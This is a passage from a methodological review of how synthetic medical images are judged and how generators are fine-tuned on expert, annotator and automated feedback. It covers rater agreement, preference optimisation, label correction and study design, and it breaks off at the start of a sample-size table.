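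The physicians' preference was clear, and because they weren't restricted to a checklist, they could penalise any fault they noticed. But an image can rank first and still be unusable. The study covered only one of the four kinds of image, and the paper doesn't say whether either physician was a radiologist.

The paper shows three failures that such a ranking could hide. An image meant to show pneumonia has no clear area of consolidation, where fluid fills the air spaces. Another, meant to show fluid around the lung, lacks a definite curved upper edge. In the third, meant to show an enlarged heart, the heart's outline is too indistinct to judge. CRAFT's checklists include consolidation, the curved edge and distinct heart borders, but the training failed to enforce these criteria.

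The comparison also doesn't test CRAFT against clinicians' labels. Its preference-optimisation baseline learned from 1,024 pairs for each dataset, but MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, chose the preferred image in each pair. On skin images, this baseline had a lower CAS than ordinary fine-tuning (0.331 against 0.376), whereas preference optimisation had worked best in the MAGIC study. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different judges, methods of making pairs and measures of success.

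The benefit for disease classifiers varied by image type. Adding CRAFT's images to the training data gave 83.8% accuracy on breast tissue, compared with 79.5% for the best alternative. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 57.0% compared with 56.6%, a difference of two correct answers out of 495.

### Checklists that software can measure

Some criteria are simple enough for an ordinary classifier to check. In *RL4Med-DDPO*, Saremi, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to draw skin lesions as seen through a dermatologist's magnifier. A classifier checked each image for six attributes: melanoma, a benign mole, hair, gel bubbles, ink and a ruler. The reward was the share of attributes that matched the prompt, so an image with five correct attributes and an unwanted ruler scored 0.83.

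After reinforcement learning, the share of images with exactly the requested attributes rose from 6.1% to 17.1%. This result also came from an attribute classifier, and no expert looked at the images. Four of the six attributes describe things in the picture other than the lesion, and none covers whether the lesion could exist.

*Compositional Reward Models for Conditional Medical Image Generation* (Tyagi, Prathosh and Mausam, 2026) addresses a weakness that RL4Med-DDPO shares with MAGIC. When a score adds up separate items, success on easy ones can hide a serious failure. The paper's system, PRISM, puts the checks in order and multiplies each score by the product of all the earlier scores, or by 0.1 if that product is below 0.1.

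Suppose an image scores 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9 on three checks. The plain average is 0.67. PRISM multiplies the second score by 0.2 and the third by 0.18, which lowers the average to 0.18. The same scores in the opposite order would give 0.62, so whoever chooses the order also decides which failures lower the result most.

For skin lesions, the first check compares the colours of the lesion and surrounding skin with real examples. The second tests whether the lesion has the requested outline, and the third tests whether a classifier recognises the diagnosis. Tyagi and colleagues put the classifier last because a generator that optimises only the classifier's confidence can learn to exploit irrelevant cues.

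A new disease classifier trained on both real images and PRISM's reached an F1 score of 50.1, compared with 43.8 when the generator had optimised a plain sum of the same checks. No clinician judged the images. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that a domain expert has to choose the checks and their order, so the expert designs the reward instead of judging images.

### What an expert doesn't write down

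Doctors write diagnostic criteria for photographs of real patients, so they don't need to check whether the anatomy is possible. Generated images, however, can show impossible anatomy. An image of a six-fingered hand with convincing scabies burrows between the fingers could meet all five items on MAGIC's scabies checklist. A dermatologist would reject the image at once, but would have had no reason to include "the hand has five fingers" in a list of signs of scabies.

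Developers can add such items once they have seen the fault. Listing every impossible feature in advance is much harder, because generators make errors unlike anything seen in patients. The experts who evaluated MAGIC scored its images only on the five items, so their scores could not reveal such errors.

A judge that marks each item separately can also miss impossible combinations. Sarcoidosis takes several forms, and MAGIC's checklist names both the face and the shins as locations and both plaques and red bumps as lesion types. The judge could therefore pass an image that puts the shin form of the disease on a face. The expert knows which features belong together, but a list of alternatives omits some of that knowledge unless someone writes out the combinations.

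Even a complete checklist depends on how the judge understands its words. Dermatologists learn what "pearly" or "violaceous" means by seeing many patients, and a model may attach the same word to a different appearance. Labelled example images can convey some of this meaning and would take a modest amount of an expert's time. In Burgess and colleagues' study, they helped vision-language models find malformed bodies. MAGIC's prompt to GPT-4o contained only the written checklist.

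### Errors that the judge and the checklist share

If the same criteria guide both training and evaluation, a mistake in them can go unnoticed, because a generator that learns to satisfy a wrong criterion scores well in both. Using a different network as the evaluator, as CRAFT does, doesn't help if the error is in the written criteria that both networks use.

Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* how a model can inherit a pattern of this kind from expert labels. They compared the *SkinCon* labels for light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that dermatologists had marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. For example, if they marked redness in half of the photographs of a disease on light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those on dark skin.

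Redness is harder to see on dark skin, especially in a photograph, so many of the missing labels are probably oversights. Li and colleagues could not confirm this, because too few photographs had suitable independent descriptions. But a model trained on the labels repeated the pattern on new images, with odds 0.25 times as high, although it was not given the patients' skin tones.

The team then tried three automatic methods for finding labels that wrongly omitted redness. All three did worse than a simple baseline that used only how often each disease was labeled with redness, not the image itself. Two of the methods look for labels that differ from the model's predictions, so they don't catch an omission when the model has also learned to leave out faint redness.

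MAGIC used its own checklists instead of the *SkinCon* labels, and most of its colour items describe how a condition looks on dark skin, as Li and colleagues recommend. This protects against an error in the criteria, but GPT-4o may still recognise those colours better on some skin tones than on others. The paper doesn't break down GPT-4o's or the experts' marks by skin tone.

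## How reliable are the experts?

Experts' verdicts have so far been the standard for judging every other signal, but experts make mistakes. Their error rate varies between telling synthetic images from real ones, judging whether an image is anatomically or biologically possible, and making a diagnosis. Researchers often treat a result on one of these tasks as evidence about another.

### Telling synthetic images from real ones

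Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, showed 24 images to 32 Romanian gastroenterologists. Eight were unaltered real images, and eight were real images that software had flipped, rotated, cropped or recoloured. Four came from CycleGAN, an older adversarial generator, and four from a diffusion model. The doctors classified each image as real, altered or synthetic.

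The doctors recognised the CycleGAN images as synthetic every time, but called the diffusion images synthetic in only 29 of 128 judgements (23%). They took the diffusion images for real 49 times and for altered photographs 50 times. The diffusion images looked no more artificial to them than the altered photographs, which they called synthetic about as often (25%). Senior doctors did no better than trainees. The test included only four diffusion images, however, and another four could easily have given a different result.

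Ioanovici and colleagues conclude that synthetic polyp images are a viable way to enlarge training datasets because most doctors can't recognise them as synthetic. But the researchers never asked the doctors whether the polyps could exist. One diffusion image that 26 of the 32 doctors mislabelled had distorted folds and unnatural lighting, according to the paper.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a larger test by Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, with 17 radiologists from six countries. Half of the X-rays were synthetic. The radiologists classified 75% correctly when the synthetic ones came from GPT-4o, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a diffusion model, they averaged 70%. Years of experience again made no difference.

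Tordjman says that the synthetic X-rays often looked "too perfect", with overly smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs. A real patient could have a very straight spine, so an expert can use this clue to spot a synthetic image even if the anatomy is possible.

In another test, Wang, Wang and colleagues gave four radiologists 1,600 chest X-rays, 1,280 of them made by recent general-purpose generators from OpenAI and Google (*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, 2026). The radiologists caught 45% of the synthetic images and wrongly called 7.6% of the real ones synthetic.

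Small studies can't establish that synthetic images are indistinguishable from real ones. In *Automated carotid artery atherosclerotic inflammation segmentation in PET using MSR-Net* (2026), five observers got 54 of 100 choices right. That is close to guessing, but the 95% interval extends to 63%.

### Diagnosing from synthetic images

Doctors can fail to recognise synthetic images and still diagnose them accurately. Wu, Kurugol and colleagues (2024), in *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, studied a shin fracture that is highly specific to child abuse. Three radiologists saw 100 real and 100 synthetic X-rays, half of each set with the fracture. They first looked for fractures without knowing that any images were synthetic. More than a month later, the researchers told them that some were and asked them to pick out the real ones.

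| Radiologist | Real or synthetic, correct | Fracture or not, correct on real images | Fracture or not, correct on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 91% | 96% |
| 2 | 55.5% | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 86% | 94% |

All three radiologists found all 50 synthetic fractures, but each missed two to four of the real ones. The synthetic fractures may have been too obvious, because the generator used classifier guidance, which can exaggerate the features that distinguish one class from another. If that happened here, the images would contain too few subtle fractures to train software well. The diagnoses show that the images contained the requested fracture, but not that the rest of the bone was anatomically possible.

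A synthetic scan can also look plausible but be wrong about the patient. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to predict how a breast MRI scan would look after an injection of contrast agent, which makes tumours stand out. Four radiologists compared the synthetic scans with the real ones for 40 patients. In 30% of the assessments, they judged that relying on the synthetic scan would cause a major change in the patient's care.

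One patient's synthetic scan looked as natural as the real one but showed the tumour in the wrong place. All four radiologists noticed the error when they saw the scans side by side. On its own, the synthetic scan could have passed for a real scan of someone else.

### Judging plausibility

Few studies test the task that Sun and colleagues gave their pathologist, and some use "plausibility" to mean something else. In *A Critical Assessment of Generative Models for Synthetic Data Augmentation* (Schaudt, Späte and colleagues, 2023), one radiologist scored 625 synthetic chest X-rays for quality and plausibility. Plausibility meant how well the lungs matched the requested diagnosis, while anatomical accuracy counted towards quality.

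One generated X-ray got the top score for quality but the lowest for plausibility, because it was meant to show bacterial pneumonia and looked more like lung cancer. Another got the top score for plausibility despite an unrealistic heart and bones, because the lungs looked healthy, as requested. A reward model trained on those plausibility scores could learn to give high scores to images with unrealistic anatomy.

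Joshi and colleagues asked radiologists to rate, from 1 to 5, how physiologically plausible the contrast agent's effect over time was. Synthetic scans averaged 2.27 and real scans only 2.71, although the effect in a real scan is possible by definition. Agreement between the radiologists was close to zero for both synthetic and real scans.

That is discouraging, but it may not apply to every kind of plausibility. Changes in brightness over several scans are probably harder to judge than a misshapen nucleus, and a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no question.

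### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A biopsy can often settle a diagnosis, but no test can show whether a synthetic cell is possible. Researchers therefore often measure how well raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who accept nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of images on which the raters agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own acceptance rate but gave verdicts at random. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

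Suppose two pathologists judge 100 synthetic cells and each accepts 40. They agree on accepting 30 and rejecting 50, so their observed agreement, P_o, is 0.80. By chance, they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so their expected agreement, P_e, is 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58.

Now suppose each pathologist accepts 90 cells and they again agree on 80. Both accept those 80, and each rejects ten that the other accepts. P_e rises to 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. The two never reject the same cell, so nothing suggests that they recognise the same faults. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for larger groups of raters.

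### How well experts and annotators agree

Several studies report agreement among annotators on generated images of everyday subjects. In *NegT2IBench* (2026), annotators checked whether statements about an image were true. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose which of two images matched the prompt. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), annotators chose the image they preferred, and in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), annotators graded images against a written explanation.

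| Judgement | Raters | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture or no fracture | 3 radiologists | 0.90 | Wu and colleagues |
| Type of breast lesion, real scans | 4 radiologists | 0.43 | Joshi and colleagues |
| Type of breast lesion, synthetic scans | 4 radiologists | 0.36 | Joshi and colleagues |
| Real, altered or synthetic polyp image | 32 gastroenterologists | 0.30 | Ioanovici and colleagues |
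| Real or synthetic infant X-ray | 3 radiologists | 0.05 | Wu and colleagues |
| Plausibility of contrast over time | 4 radiologists | Near 0 | Joshi and colleagues |
| Whether a statement is true of an image | 3 annotators per image | 0.72 | *NegT2IBench* |
| Which image matches the prompt | Pairs of annotators | 0.68 | *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* |
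| Which image is better, or a tie | 3 annotators | 0.49 | *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* |
| Grade against an explanation | 4 annotators | 0.35 | *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* |

Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so small differences between studies mean little. But the same three radiologists had a kappa of 0.90 on one question and 0.05 on another, which suggests that the question can matter more than the raters' training.

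Agreement also falls when the decisive feature is small. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), participants diagnosed real lymph-node slides. The average kappa was 0.77 across normal slides and those with large tumour deposits, but 0.38 across normal slides and those with very small deposits. Judgements of fine chromatin texture might be similarly inconsistent.

Experts can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists tried to tell real MRI scans from synthetic ones. Their answers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85, but they were right 49% and 52% of the time because both called more than 80% of the scans real.

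### Shifting standards, fatigue and surrounding images

Experts' standards can change with what they know about a set of images. In a study by Tordjman and colleagues, only seven of 17 radiologists noticed synthetic images while diagnosing X-rays and rating their quality, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After the researchers revealed that some of the X-rays were synthetic, the same radiologists could identify many of the synthetic ones.

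The warning can also make people too suspicious. In the infant fracture study, one radiologist called only 14 of the 200 images real, and 12 of those were synthetic. If experts' verdicts serve as a reward, the labels can change because the experts became more or less strict, even if the images stay the same. This may explain why Sun and colleagues' acceptance rate fell from 38% to 21%.

Experts can also differ greatly on the same images. One of Wang and colleagues' radiologists recognized 146 of one generator's 320 X-rays as synthetic, while another recognized 15.

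The researchers then took one type of synthetic X-ray that each radiologist had missed and showed it next to a real one. The radiologists now picked out the synthetic image 79% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84% for Google's. Guessing would be right half the time, so they probably recognised about 58% and 69% of the synthetic images and guessed the rest. Knowing that exactly one image in each pair was synthetic may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that experts who see images one at a time miss faults that a comparison would reveal.

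Fatigue is harder to assess. Wang and colleagues' radiologists judged 1,600 images each, and Sun and colleagues' pathologist judged 3,936, but neither paper reports whether verdicts changed as the work went on. *PathoGaze1.0* cites a study of real lymph-node slides in which agreement among pathologists was fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.61 in one round and 0.68 three months later. Individual pathologists could still have changed their answers between rounds.

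### Faults that appear only across a set

An expert who sees one image at a time can't detect a lack of variety. Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues (2023), in *Denoising diffusion probabilistic models for 3D medical image generation*, measured variety with MS-SSIM, which compares the structure of two images at several scales and equals 1 if they are identical. Pairs of real brain scans averaged 0.81, pairs from a diffusion model 0.86, and pairs from an adversarial generator 0.9996. The adversarial generator was making nearly the same brain every time, so an expert could have approved every image if that brain was anatomically correct.

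The diffusion model's smaller loss of variety also can't be seen in single scans. One radiologist found no more than minor anatomical errors in any of its 50 brain scans. "Too perfect" X-rays are similar, because one very straight spine is possible but a whole set of them does not represent real patients.

Copied training images are an even bigger problem for expert feedback, because an expert would have to remember the whole training set to spot them, while software can compare each image with it. A real source image can also make a generated image harder for experts to detect. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists caught 56% of the X-rays that the generators made from text alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real, healthy X-ray.

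Wrong proportions are also hard to see in a small sample. Suppose 20% of real mature neutrophils are band cells, but only 10% of the generated ones are. Sun and colleagues' expert evaluated 25 generated images of each cell type. In a sample of that size, about two or three would be band cells instead of five, but even a model with the right proportions would produce two or fewer about 10% of the time. Among 1,000 images, there would be about 100 instead of 200, a gap far too large to be chance. A classifier could count them quickly, but someone would first have to train it to recognise band cells.

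### What noisy labels do to a reward model

Random mistakes do limited damage if there are enough labels. If an expert misjudged a random 20% of images, a well-trained reward model would score plausible images 0.8 and implausible ones 0.2. Those scores still separate the two groups clearly, so stronger steering can make up for much of the noise.

Getting more verdicts on each image also helps. If three experts each make independent mistakes on 20% of images, their majority verdict is wrong on only about 10%. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) randomly reversed 10% of the comparisons that supplied the reward during training and found only a small drop in performance.

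Mistakes that raters share are more serious than individual ones, because neither stronger steering nor more labels from the same kind of expert can correct them. Two neuroradiologists, for example, agreed closely with each other while performing no better than chance.

Noise also limits how well developers can test a reward model. If two equally accurate experts make independent mistakes and agree on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts about whether an image is plausible, each is right about 89% of the time. A perfect reward model would match either expert's labels only about 89% of the time. A model that matched one expert more often would have learned some of that expert's habits too.

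Researchers sometimes treat agreement between people as the ceiling for a model. *UrbanAlign* (2026) does this for judgements of real street photographs, on which two halves of a group of raters agreed 83.5% of the time. *NegT2IBench* rejects this ceiling because a model can match the consensus of several people better than any one person does. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, an automated judge had a kappa of 0.73 with the annotators' majority, while pairs of annotators averaged 0.53. A reward model trained on several experts' labels could likewise be more consistent than any of them, but it would repeat the mistakes that most of them make.

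## How can human and automated signals be compared fairly?

A fair comparison needs generators that differ only in who or what labelled their training images. Sun and colleagues' bone marrow study also varied other things, probably including the steering mechanism, so its results can't be credited to the pathologist alone. Several studies of everyday images come closer to this, but none used experts.

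### One set of images, several sets of labels

Suppose a model generates 2,000 pairs of bone marrow cell images, with the same cell type requested for both images in a pair. Each signal source picks the more plausible image in every pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each source's choices. DPO suits this comparison because it accepts labels from any source without needing a reward model. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning the training settings for each source.

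A fair comparison also depends on the form of the answer. If the sources accept or reject single images, a pair is useful only when one image passes and the other fails. At the 38% acceptance rate of Sun and colleagues' pathologist, about 47% of random pairs would qualify. With a lenient judge that accepts 95% of images, fewer than 10% would qualify, so its generator would learn from far fewer pairs. A forced choice between the two images gives every source one answer per pair, but the source must then prefer one image even when both show impossible cells.

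| Generator | Labels it learns from | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Starting quality |
| Random | A coin flip for each pair | Effects of fine-tuning that need no information |
| Real images | None, only ordinary training on real images | Gains from extra training data |
| Classifier | Higher probability for the requested cell type | What class labels alone can achieve |
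| Annotators | Choices by people without medical training | How much depends on expertise |
| Vision-language judge | Choices by a model using an expert's checklist | How much expertise fits into written criteria |
| Experts | Choices by pathologists | The effect of expert judgement |
| Mixture | Experts for a quarter of the pairs, the judge for the rest | Whether a few expert labels can correct many cheap ones |

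If the generators that learn from feedback also train on real images, as they did in Sun and colleagues' study, every fine-tuned generator needs the same amount of real-image training.

The random labels are worth including because a generator's scores can rise even if it has not learned the preferences in its training data. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) used the reward that DPO implies to test whether fine-tuned generators could tell which of two images people had preferred. On 5,000 pairs, a generator trained with standard DPO was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, although methods of this kind scored well with reward models. Wallace and colleagues reported 61% and 72% for their two generators on a similar test, so the result depends heavily on the setup.

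### Matching the distance from the original

Training on human and automated labels for the same number of steps may not steer the generator equally strongly. When human raters disagree about a pair of images, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite gap between the images' implied rewards. If a network always ranks the same image higher, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The network can therefore push the generator further than the human raters do, even if its labels are no more accurate.

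For samplers that add noise at each step, there is a convenient measure of distance. Both the fine-tuned and the original generator draw the next image from a normal distribution with the same variance σ_t², but with different means, μ_θ and μ_ref. Adding up the divergence over all the steps gives

D = E[ Σ_t ‖μ_θ(x_t) − μ_ref(x_t)‖² / (2σ_t²) ]

where E is the average over sampling runs of the fine-tuned generator. If the means are 0.1 standard deviations apart at each of 50 steps, D is 50 × 0.005 = 0.25. D is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two generators' finished images.

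Researchers can save several versions of each generator during training and compare those with similar values of D. But comparing them at only one distance could underrate a good signal, because training on it may move a generator further before the images deteriorate. It is better to plot plausibility against D for every source, and also compare each generator at its best distance. Researchers should choose that distance using a separate set of expert verdicts, so that lucky results in the final evaluation don't influence the choice.

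### The same images with human and machine labels

In an early comparison of human and automated signals, Wallace and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of choices made by users of a public web application. They then replaced the users' choices with those of PickScore, a reward model, and trained again on the same images. The win rate in a test of general preference rose from 59.8% to 63.3%.

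If the test used all 1,632 prompts in the benchmark, a rough 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 6.8 percentage points. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. The steering strength may also have differed, because the paper gives β = 5,000 for the PickScore run and β = 2,000 for its main results with this generator.

The experiment isn't a clean comparison of people with a machine, because PickScore was trained on people's choices from an earlier version of Pick-a-Pic. It agreed with the users on 64% of validation pairs, so relabelling probably reversed about a third of the choices. Many of those may have reflected careless clicks or unusual tastes, which a network trained on many users would smooth out. Wallace and colleagues describe the relabelling as a form of data cleaning. The result suggests that a model of many people's choices can be a better training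 signal than the individual choices, at least for general preference.

In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a similar pair of generators on the first 100,000 rows of Pick-a-Pic, one with the users' labels and one with labels from ImageReward. They used both only as starting points for another method, and evaluated their generators with reward models.

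*Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Karthik, Coskun and colleagues, 2024) includes random labels. The team used four newer generators to make new images for Pick-a-Pic's prompts, then had reward models label them. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL. Software that answers questions about each image measures prompt match, and a separate scoring model measures visual quality.

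| Training | Prompt match | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| DPO, random labels | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| DPO, human labels on the older images | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary training on preferred images only | 76.56 | 0.78 |
| DPO, labels from HPS | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| DPO, labels from five reward models | 78.84 | 0.81 |

Random labels raised the prompt score by 1.0 point, about half the gain from human labels. They contain no information about quality, and on average the DPO loss for random labels is already at its lowest before training. The gain must therefore come from chance or from a side effect of fine-tuning. Without this control, a reader could take a one-point gain as evidence that a signal works.

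Ordinary training on the preferred images achieved nearly half the gain of the best DPO run in the table, so much of the improvement came from training on good images. Training on machine labels also worked better than training on human labels, but the machine-labeled images were newer and better. Karthik and colleagues acknowledge that image quality matters in this comparison, so their table can't show which labels were better.

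### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

A mixture of sources could keep most of the experts' accuracy at a lower cost. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, developed a way to combine a small set of human labels with a larger set of machine labels. It works as follows:

1. People label a random subset of the pairs. In the main experiments, this was 1,250 of 5,000.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, labels all the pairs, including those people have labelled.
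3. The training program computes the average DPO loss over all 5,000 pairs, using the machine labels.
4. On the 1,250 human-labelled pairs, it computes the average loss with human labels and subtracts the average loss with machine labels.
5. It adds this difference to the loss from step 3 and trains on the total.

Step 4 estimates how much the machine's mistakes distort the loss. Because people labelled a random subset, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss from human labels on every pair, no matter how inaccurate the machine labels are.

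The method can also be written as ordinary training with adjusted labels. Let z be the human label for a pair and g the machine label, where 1 means that the second image is better and 0 that the first is. If n of N pairs have human labels, the adjusted label for those pairs is

g + (N/n) · (z − g)

The other pairs keep the machine's label, g. Here N/n is 4, so a pair that the machine labels 0 and a person labels 1 gets an adjusted label of 4. In the opposite case, the adjusted label is −3.

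To see why this works, suppose that in 100 similar pairs the machine always chooses the first image (labelled 0) and people would always choose the second (labelled 1). If people have labelled 25 of the pairs, those 25 get a label of 4 and the other 75 keep a label of 0. The average is 1, the same as if people had labelled all 100.

Large adjusted labels also add noise. With a label of 4, the loss for a single pair has no lower limit, so a network could keep reducing it by memorising individual pairs, without learning anything general. The machine labeller must also not have been trained on the same human labels. Otherwise it would reproduce them on those pairs, the correction would shrink towards zero, and the labeller's mistakes on all the other pairs would remain.

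Pham and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO on two collections of human preferences and two generators. These are the PickScore results, where higher is better:

| Training labels | FiFA, SD 1.5 | FiFA, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
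| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

The corrected mixture matched or slightly exceeded fully human-labelled training in all four comparisons. This was easy on HPDv2 because quadrupling the human labels hardly changed the score. The strongest result is for SDXL on FiFA, where the extra human labels raised the score by 0.27 and the corrected machine labels raised it by 0.26.

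It is less clear that the correction explains these results. Qwen's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs. At that rate, a standard variance calculation for the start of training suggests that the corrected mixture contains about as much information as 1,470 human labels, far fewer than 5,000. CLIP's labels matched only about half the time and should have made training noisier than using 1,250 human labels alone. Yet with CLIP's labels, SD 1.5 reached 21.90 on FiFA, almost the same as with Qwen's. Some of the gain must have another cause, perhaps stronger steering from the large adjusted labels. On SDXL, CLIP's labels brought no gain over the human labels alone, so better machine labels did help there.

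*Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents FiFA, a selection of choices made by Pick-a-Pic's users rather than by experts. The selection favoured pairs whose PickScores were far apart, and prompts that were clear and varied. PickScore therefore helped determine the training pairs, and it was later used to grade the generators.

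Pham and colleagues evaluated their final images with PickScore, HPSv2, an aesthetic score and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with human judges. On 200 prompts with SDXL, Gemini chose images from the generator trained on the corrected mixture about 57% of the time and images from the generator trained entirely on human labels 27% to 31% of the time, on both general preference and visual appeal. PickScore had rated the two generators almost equal. Gemini and Qwen are both vision-language models and may favour similar images, which would give an advantage to the generator that learned mostly from Qwen. The method is promising for expert labels, but the evidence that it can replace human labels comes entirely from automated judges.

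### Real images as the preferred examples

Training pairs can also come from real images, without anyone comparing generated ones. *RealDPO* (2025) used real data as the preferred sample in each pair. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did the same with professional photographs. Software found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an older image generator redrew it, usually badly. The original served as the preferred image and the altered copy as the rejected one.

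In the first stage of training, the generator learned to favour real photographs over its own images. In the second, it was trained with DPO on the pairs of original and altered photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5's average score from HPSv3, a reward model, was 5.98 before training, 6.83 after the first stage alone, 6.11 after the second alone and 7.33 after both. Contrasting real photographs with the generator's own images therefore raised the score more than contrasting them with altered copies.

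Training on 512 pairs matched or beat training on 851,000 human-labelled pairs on most measures. Stable Diffusion 3.5's HPSv3 score rose from 10.03 to 12.77 with the 512 pairs, and to 10.79 with the human-labelled pairs. But the images in the human-labelled pairs came from older generators and were probably worse than what Stable Diffusion 3.5 already made. The two training sets therefore differ in their images as well as in the source of their labels.

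PickScore also selected the 512 pairs from about 4,000 candidates and then served as one of the evaluators. This overlap doesn't explain the whole improvement, because scores from other reward models rose too. Without any selection, the method still beat the original generator on every measure. A study with 18 people compared the generators on 60 prompts. Most participants preferred the new generator to the human-labelled one on 19 of the 30 anime and concept art prompts, which is too few to rule out an even split.

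This approach is attractive for medical images because a real cell is possible by definition. People still have to identify the cell type and choose good examples, but they don't have to judge every synthetic image. The weakness is in the rejected images, because some redrawn regions may show possible cells, and the generator may learn to avoid traces of the redrawing software instead of impossible anatomy. Chen and colleagues got similar scores when the rejected images were complete images made by Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself, so the method can at least use a generator's own mistakes. The controlled design could include a second version of the real-images generator trained this way.

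### Evaluators that had no part in the training

Every signal contains some error, and training on it rewards that error along with true quality. Suppose sources A and B each score images as true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error vary by the same amount. Steering a generator until A's average score rises by 1 raises true quality by 0.5 and A's error by 0.5. Steering another generator equally hard with B's scores also raises true quality by 0.5.

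| Generator | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered with A | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Steered with B | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The generators are equally good, but A's scores make the first look twice as improved as the second, and B's scores do the reverse. A separate evaluator helps only if its errors differ from those of the training signal. If a third evaluator's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with A's, the third evaluator's scores would show a gain of 0.8 for the first generator.

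Published results show the same problem. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), DPO on labels from VILA, an aesthetic scorer, did well on VILA's own score but significantly lowered VQAScore, which measures prompt match. Wallace and colleagues also found that labels from an aesthetic model raised the aesthetic score but lowered the match between image and text. The bias isn't always large. Karthik and colleagues used VQAScore both as one of five labellers and as an evaluator, yet those labels led to a VQAScore of 86.27, barely above the 86.22 from HPS labels alone.

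The experts who evaluate a generator should be different people from those who supplied its training labels, preferably from another institution. If a pathologist dislikes pale cytoplasm and rejects some plausible cells because of it, a generator trained on those verdicts will make fewer pale cells, and the same pathologist would then rate the generator too highly. If the vision-language judge used a checklist, whoever wrote it shouldn't be an evaluator either.

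The evaluators should see images from all the generators, mixed with some real ones, in random order and without knowing where any image came from. If they reject 10% of the real images, a generator whose images they accept 85% of the time is already close to the practical limit. The evaluators could also rank the images side by side, as *CRAFT*'s physicians did, with instructions not to guess the method. Ranking makes small differences easier to see, but each image also needs a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is plausible. Reporting the evaluators' kappa would show how much they agree beyond chance.

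Any automated evaluators should use different networks and training labels from the training signals. CRAFT used separate networks but built its scores from the same kinds of criteria. To measure variety, researchers should compare each generator's images with real images that no generator trained on, separately for each cell type. To test practical usefulness, they can train a disease or cell-type classifier on each generator's images and test it on real images from another hospital. They should repeat that training several times, since small differences between single runs mean little.

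### How many images the experts must judge

Suppose that two generators make plausible images at rates p₁ and p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of images needed from each is about

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Smaller differences take many more images to detect. Distinguishing 75% from 60% takes about 150 images per generator, while distinguishing 75% from 70% takes about 1,250.

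The formula assumes that every verdict is correct. If experts misjudge a random 10% of images, true rates of 75% and 60% appear as 70% and 58%, and the number of images needed rises from 150 to about 250. Testing several pairs of generators raises the number further. With four planned comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance level for each to 1.25%, which requires about 42% more images.

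Verdicts from the same expert also tend to resemble each other. If every expert judges equal numbers of images from all the generators, a strict expert lowers all the scores equally, which has little effect on the comparison. But experts may disagree about how much better one generator is. For example, even if the experts divide the images equally among themselves, the gap between two generators might vary from expert to expert with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

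| Plausible images | Images per generator, ignoring differences between experts | With 3 experts | With 16 experts |
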